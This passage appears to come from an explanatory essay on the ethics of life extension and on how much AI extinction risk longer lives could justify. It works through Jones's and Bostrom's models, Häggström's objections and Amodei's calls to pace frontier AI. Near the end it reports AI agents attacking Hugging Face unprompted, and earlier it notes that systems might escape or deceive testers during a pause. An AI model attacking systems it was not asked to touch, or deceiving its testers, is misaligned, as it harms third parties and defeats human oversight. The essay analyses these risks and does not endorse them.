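Bostrom suggests that people now aged about 80 have the shortest expected lifespans overall, because today's children in rich countries may benefit from decades of medical progress. Counting expected total years would therefore make the 80-year-olds worse off than the children. A defender of fair innings would have more reason to resist this measure, because the 80-year-olds have already lived their years and the children may never get the ones Bostrom expects.

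### People who have not been born

If the world could support only a limited number of people at once, longer lives would leave room for fewer births. Singer explored this problem in 1991 with an imaginary drug, which the philosopher Russell Blackford describes in an article for the technology ethics institute IEET (2009). The drug slows ageing from middle age and extends the average life from 75 years to 150. People spend the extra years in roughly the health of today's 60- or 70-year-olds and enjoy them slightly less than their earlier years. To keep the population within the world's resources, only half as many people are born.

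Suppose each year before age 75 contains one unit of happiness and each later year contains 0.8. The table compares two people who live one after the other with one person who takes the drug.

| What counts | Two lives of 75 years | One life of 150 years | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | 150 | 135 | no drug |
| Average happiness per year | 1 | 0.9 | no drug |
| Average happiness per life | 75 | 135 | drug |
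| Happiness of the person who exists either way | 75 | 135 | drug |

Singer recommended against developing the drug because it would reduce total happiness. His argument relies on an *impersonal view*, on which the lives of people who might or might not exist also count. Blackford finds the conclusion paradoxical because everyone who takes the drug is better off. In *Double your life span* (2007), he says there would be nobody to feel sorry for. In the later article, he argues we should aim for the most fortunate lives rather than the largest sum of happiness.

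On a *person-affecting view*, what matters is the good of people who exist or will exist regardless of our choice. This view supports giving the drug to its first users, because people already alive would gain from it and a person who was never born could not lose anything. It gives much less guidance about later generations, because the decision would change who was born.

Singer's conclusion also depends on how happy people are in later life. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, cites research that people are happiest, on average, in their later years. If each year after 75 contained 1.1 units, the drug would raise the total to 157.5. But nobody knows how people would feel at 130. Jean Kazez suggests in *Life extension puzzle continued* (2010) that even the first half of life might be less happy, because people would have fewer children and grow up without siblings.

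The assumption about births matters more. If low fertility made it unnecessary to halve births, total happiness would rise from 150 to 270. By 2012 Singer was more sympathetic to longer lives, suggesting that fewer, longer lives might be better because only people who are born can know what they lose by dying. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no reason to think a society with fewer people living longer lives would be better than one with more people living shorter lives.

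*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius, 2008) compares extending lives with replacing people when total happiness is the same. In one outcome, 5 billion people live for 100 years and another 5 billion then replace them. In the other, the first 5 billion live for 200 years. Many people would prefer the longer lives. In a survey of 198 Britons reported in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, 69 percent preferred a world of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. The preference began to reverse at about 150 years.

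One way to justify the preference is to say that a new life improves the world only if its total wellbeing exceeds a positive *critical level*, k. If a century of life contains wellbeing w, then n people living for 200 years are better than 2n people living for 100 by

n(2w − k) − 2n(w − k) = nk

But this implies that a life that is worth living but falls below k makes the world worse. Enough such lives would then be worse than a smaller number of lives full of suffering, which Arrhenius finds unacceptable.

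Another way is to say that people are harmed if they could have lived for 200 years but get only 100, whereas people who never exist are not harmed at all. Arrhenius rejects this too, because it leads to implausible conclusions in other cases. Lewis shows that views which consider only people who exist in both outcomes can go round in a circle. Imagine three possible worlds:

- In the first, Ann has 2 units of wellbeing and Ben has 1.
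- In the second, Ben has 2 and Cara has 1.
- In the third, Cara has 2 and Ann has 1.

Ben is better off in the second world than in the first, Cara is better off in the third than in the second, and Ann is better off in the first than in the third. So each world is better than the one before it, but the first is also better than the third.

Lewis argued that a limited supply of life should go to new people before it extends lives that are already worth living. For example, if a life's value is the square root of its length, two lives of 75 years are together worth 17.3, while one of 150 years is worth 12.2. But the same formula gives 150 one-year lives a total value of 150, which is absurd. Lewis recognised this problem and thought the best length might be somewhat shorter than today's natural lifespan. He has since come to support life extension tentatively.

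Han and de Magalhães give priority to people alive now because they consider the claims of future people too uncertain. This reasoning is stronger for people whose existence depends on our choices than for future people in general. Many people will be born in 2060 whatever we decide, even if we cannot say who they will be. If a government borrowed money to treat today's 50-year-olds, people born in 2060 would have to help repay it, and they would also have a strong claim to the treatment.

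## How much AI risk longer lives could justify

People alive now can benefit from a treatment for ageing only if it arrives before they die, which gives them a reason to want advanced AI soon. But the same AI could kill everyone. In two recent models, the largest extinction risk worth taking for AI's benefits ranges from about 2 percent to 97 percent. The range is wide mainly because the models include different benefits and different people.

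### Jones's planner

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who must decide whether to switch on an AI that would make everyone richer but might cause human extinction. People face the risk only once, at the start. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, giving less weight to later years. If U is that total and δ is the chance of extinction, switching on the AI is worthwhile when

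(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people have a 1 percent yearly risk of death, which gives an average life of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the risk of death either stays the same or halves.

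The answer also depends on how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion, or γ. When a person's consumption doubles, the value to her of another dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. The table gives Jones's results for δ*.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
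|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7 percent, while halving mortality raises the limit to about 30 percent. Wealth justifies so little risk because it can improve a year of life only so much. Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. With γ at 2, the satisfaction from a year is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The average American now gets 6, and no amount of wealth could raise that above 7.

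The value of longer lives has no such ceiling, because each extra year adds another 6 or more. Whether a person dies from AI or from cancer, she loses the years she would otherwise have had, so Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

For γ = 2, total wellbeing per person alive at the start is

U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly risk of death, g is growth, and 0.01 is the yearly discount after allowing for births. U is 325 without AI and 341.7 with faster growth, so δ* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If mortality also halves, U is 458 and δ* is 29 percent. Halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26 percent.

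Halving mortality would double the average lifespan in Jones's model, from 100 years to 200. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of life expectancy was only about 12 percent higher for rapid AI progress than for slow. With a 12 percent gain and 10 percent growth, the formula gives a limit of about 10 percent. If AI ended ageing and cut the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400, the limit would be about 50 percent.

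In a simpler model, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year that people use it. With γ at 1, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of killing them all. With γ at 2, the planner should run it for only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, the planner should never switch the AI on at either value of γ.

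Nobody knows the yearly risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, so the model is more useful for comparing benefits than for making the decision. Jones says much the same about his own results. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, also reports his concern that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

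Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before switching it on. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, tested a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent of its original level. In most cases the pause did more harm than good, because it postponed the extra growth. It helped only when extra wealth kept much of its value, and then only if it cut the risk by 10 percent or the planner cared a lot about the future. Houlden counted the delay to wealth but not the delay to longer lives, which is the main cost that concerns Bostrom.

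### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and asks when they should want *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, because people who avoid the risk will still die within a few decades. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics often use.

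His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 if it succeeds and ends ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below 97 percent. More generally, launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

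where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The table applies this formula to smaller gains as well.

| Years left after success | Highest acceptable risk | If life also becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 20% | 60% |
| 43 | 7% | 53% |

Bostrom's 33 percent limit assumes a gain of 20 years. Curing cancer would add roughly three years, and curing all fatal diseases might add about ten in a rich country. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on ending ageing, and the medical progress that most forecasters expect would justify far less risk.

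The limits also vary with age. For a gain of 20 years, an 80-year-old with ten years left could accept a risk of up to 67 percent, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left could accept only 25 percent. The surgery comparison fits the 80-year-old much better, because the 20-year-old is not seriously ill and a safer operation might become available in the decades they have left.

### How long to wait

People do not have to choose between launching now and never launching. If safety research makes AI less dangerous each year, they can wait, but some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction f each year, so that after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − f). Average life expectancy is then

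E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the logarithm is zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

For example, suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 20 percent of its level each year. Then r is 0.223, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The expression inside the logarithm is 2.04, so t* is about 3.2 years. By then the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent. Waiting raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,169.

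At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but waiting that year would expose people to about a two percent chance of dying before the launch. The risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), depends on how fast safety improves, as the table shows, but not on the initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
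|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom points out that both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and need not last long if it is fast. An uncomfortable implication is that people should accept more danger if they are worse at making AI safe.

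The formula also overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5 percent yearly risk of death. Only about 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will face their highest risk of death later. With a death rate close to that, the same example gives a wait of roughly eight years and a launch at about 3 percent risk. The case for launching eventually is unchanged, but people have considerably more time to make AI safe than his formula implies.

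### Discounting, caution and priority

People may value distant years less. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years to them now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between building advanced AI now and never building it, the highest risk that longer lives could justify then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the timing example, the best wait rises only from 3.2 years to 3.7.

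Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if superintelligence makes life much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait in the example falls to 1.5 years and people launch at a risk of 14 percent. Bostrom finds that once the future is good enough, further improvements hardly change the best launch date, because people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching that future.

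People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom models this caution by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies of people's health choices. This change lengthens most of the waits before launch and makes immediate launch the best choice in fewer cases. Without discounting, though, it lowers the limit on acceptable risk for a 1,400-year life only from 97 percent to 93 percent.

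The weakening of psychological links over time, which Parfit and McMahan describe, would matter more. If a 40-year-old keeps 99 percent of her psychology each year and values future years less as those links weaken, never dying is worth only three times as much to her as living to 80. She should then accept no more than about a 67 percent risk of dying from AI for the chance of never dying.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from success, and many of them do not have time to wait. How much priority the old should have depends on which measure of age is right. He accepts that the best wait becomes much longer if years beyond 70 add little to a life. His argument about poverty assumes that poor people would get the treatment. If they had to wait decades for it, they could face the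 danger from AI years before they received the main benefit.

### A pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In his more detailed model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress for several more years, after which further research achieves little.

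On these assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months or years at that late stage. Bostrom's calculations also often favour speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner. He summarises the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than demonstrates. If dangerous systems escaped or deceived their testers during the pause, having the real system could increase the risk instead of reducing it.

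Testing can help people decide how long to pause. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five. Developers repeat the test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The test can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and keep waiting after repeated failures. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

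A pause could also go wrong. Bostrom warns that developers might move their work to secret or military programmes, or that governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause. Computers and algorithms could also improve during the pause, making progress more sudden when it resumed. He sees fewer dangers in a leading developer pausing to take precautions while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. It may therefore be too short to make much difference.

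### Objections to the calculations

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Häggström considers this a way to argue for recklessness while avoiding responsibility for it. That is too harsh, since Bostrom's title makes clear that the paper is about "existing people", but the omission still matters because existing people often care about what happens after they die.

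Bostrom considers people's concern for relatives. An old woman may favour a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Concern for people not yet born does not cancel out, because his calculation leaves out their interests. Even a modest concern for them could change the result. In the timing example, waiting ten years instead of 3.2 would reduce existing people's life expectancy by about 8 percent but lower the risk at launch from 9.8 percent to 2.1 percent.

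Häggström also objects that nobody has consented to the gamble. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people, but not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation is in the patient's interest.

A defender of an early launch could reply that delay also affects people without their consent, including a dying man who would gladly accept the risk. But allowing someone to die of old age differs from exposing everyone to a new danger, and a majority vote would at least give the dying man a say. He might well be outvoted, since most Americans in the 2013 Pew survey said they would not want treatment to live to 120, even though the question mentioned no risk of extinction.

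Unequal access would also change the calculation, because Bostrom's main models give everyone the longer life. In the choice between launching now and never, making everyone wait 15 years after the launch for treatment would lower the limit only from 97 percent to 96. Permanent exclusion would lower it much more. If 1 percent of people lived for another 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average remaining life expectancy would be about 54 years and the limit would be 25 percent. Even 25 percent is too high, because the other 99 percent would share the danger without any benefit and would have no reason to accept it.

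People might also live longer without taking on the risks of superintelligence, because more limited AI could help researchers find treatments for ageing. Bostrom acknowledges that such treatments could justify waiting much longer to launch superintelligence, even before people receive them, because confidently expecting to live longer would already make the launch less urgent. He calculates the effect of a steep fall in mortality, but does not estimate how likely such a fall is.

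This gap weakens the case for haste. If ordinary medical progress halved the yearly risk of death in the timing example, the best time to wait before launch would nearly double to 6.2 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 9.8 to 5 percent. But nobody can rely on such progress, and proving that a drug slows ageing could take longer than either wait.

Häggström's last worry is that powerful people will use Bostrom's calculations to justify a launch. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him "nightmares". Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". That is a fair description of the paper, but people can still quote a striking number from it and leave out the caveat.

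The 97 percent figure would be a poor guide to policy even if every number behind it were right. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The formula would then justify a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would consider that mass murder. Average life expectancy doesn't account for the wrong done to the people who die, or for the difference between a disaster with survivors and extinction.

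Jones recognises the same problem in his own model, where a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He suggests that people who think extinction is worse might accept less risk from AI.

Both models also treat failure as death, although some failures could be better or worse than that. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk. But a superintelligence might allow a tyrant to rule permanently, and people who no longer aged could suffer under that rule for centuries. Even a small chance of this could lower the acceptable risk considerably.

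### Counting everyone who might ever live

On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If each supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion lives.

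Despite this argument for speed, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more to someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settlers who arrive late would miss only a small part of the future, whereas extinction would forfeit all of it. If the future is a billion years long, reducing *existential risk*, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay.

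In the timing example, this choice lengthens the wait from 3.2 years, when only existing people count, to about 79 years, when a billion-year future counts too. With that future at stake, people should keep waiting until another year of research would cut the risk by less than one in a billion.

Waiting so long makes sense only if the world is safe in the meantime. If engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and superintelligence would remove that risk, the best wait drops to about 17 years. On the impersonal view, a fairly early launch can therefore be best if the world without superintelligence is dangerous enough, but extra years of life for existing people barely affect the date.

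Jones seems to reach a different conclusion, although his planner also counts future generations. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3 percent if AI does not affect mortality, but raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. Longer lives would benefit every later generation, and those gains add up. In a simpler example without discounting, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the total amount of life and so justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

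The two results differ because Jones's planner must either accept the risk now or deny longer lives to every future generation. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that people who wait still get the benefits later. Bostrom's assumption is more convincing over a long future, since there is little reason to think that people who declined one dangerous AI in the 2020s would never learn to slow ageing. Jones also says that delaying AI until it is safer may be best.

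Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive today would die of old age during a delay. In his recent paper, he works out that comparison in detail without withdrawing his earlier argument for safety.

### Amodei and the cost of delay

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, even though Amodei still forecast rapid cures and had strong reasons to want them. He recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago.

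Amodei gives two reasons. AI has begun to help build its successors, and he fears its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. A large group of OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thinks a more capable group with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

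Amodei uses his father's death to illustrate the harm of delay, but he does not base his case for slowing down on a count of lives. A rough count also supports slowing down. In each year of delay, people die whom AI would have saved, while each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction saves, on average, 83 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive.

| Share of today's deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many |
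|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

If AI could prevent every death, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone by 1.5 percentage points to save as many existing people as would die during the delay. Someone who put that risk at 10 percent would need the delay to remove about a seventh of it. Someone who put it at 1 percent could not justify the delay this way unless AI would prevent only some of the deaths. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger in either case.

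Slower progress at the most advanced AI companies might also delay cures by less than the table assumes. Researchers could keep using existing models to search for drugs, and recruiting and treating trial patients would take just as long. Amodei expects progress to seem fast even if companies slow down. The delay would be longer if stopping ageing required the most advanced models.

In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei compared caution to accepting 9 percent economic growth instead of 10 to "buy insurance against all of these risks". In Jones's model with γ at 2, that slower growth would be worth accepting if it reduced extinction risk by just 0.2 percentage points. This comparison makes caution easier to defend than one about medicine would, because people can make up for lost growth later but cannot bring back those who die waiting for a cure.

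Two months after calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good criticism of any model used only to decide whether to accept a given risk. In Bostrom's timing model, such choices would affect how quickly the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent of its level each year, the best choice is to launch at once. If better research and regulation made it fall by 20 percent of its level each year, it would be better to wait until the risk had halved.

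Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes speed limits instead. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to superintelligence to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop.

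Häggström supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous stage. Fourteen days for each would total 84 days. If this delayed the whole field and safety improved as fast as in the timing example, the risk would fall from 20 percent to about 19 percent. That would save an average of 83 million existing people, while about 14 million people would die of all causes during the delay. The 84 days are still a fourteenth of the 3.2 years that Bostrom's formula gives in the same example. Anthropic's rivals also have not agreed to wait with it.
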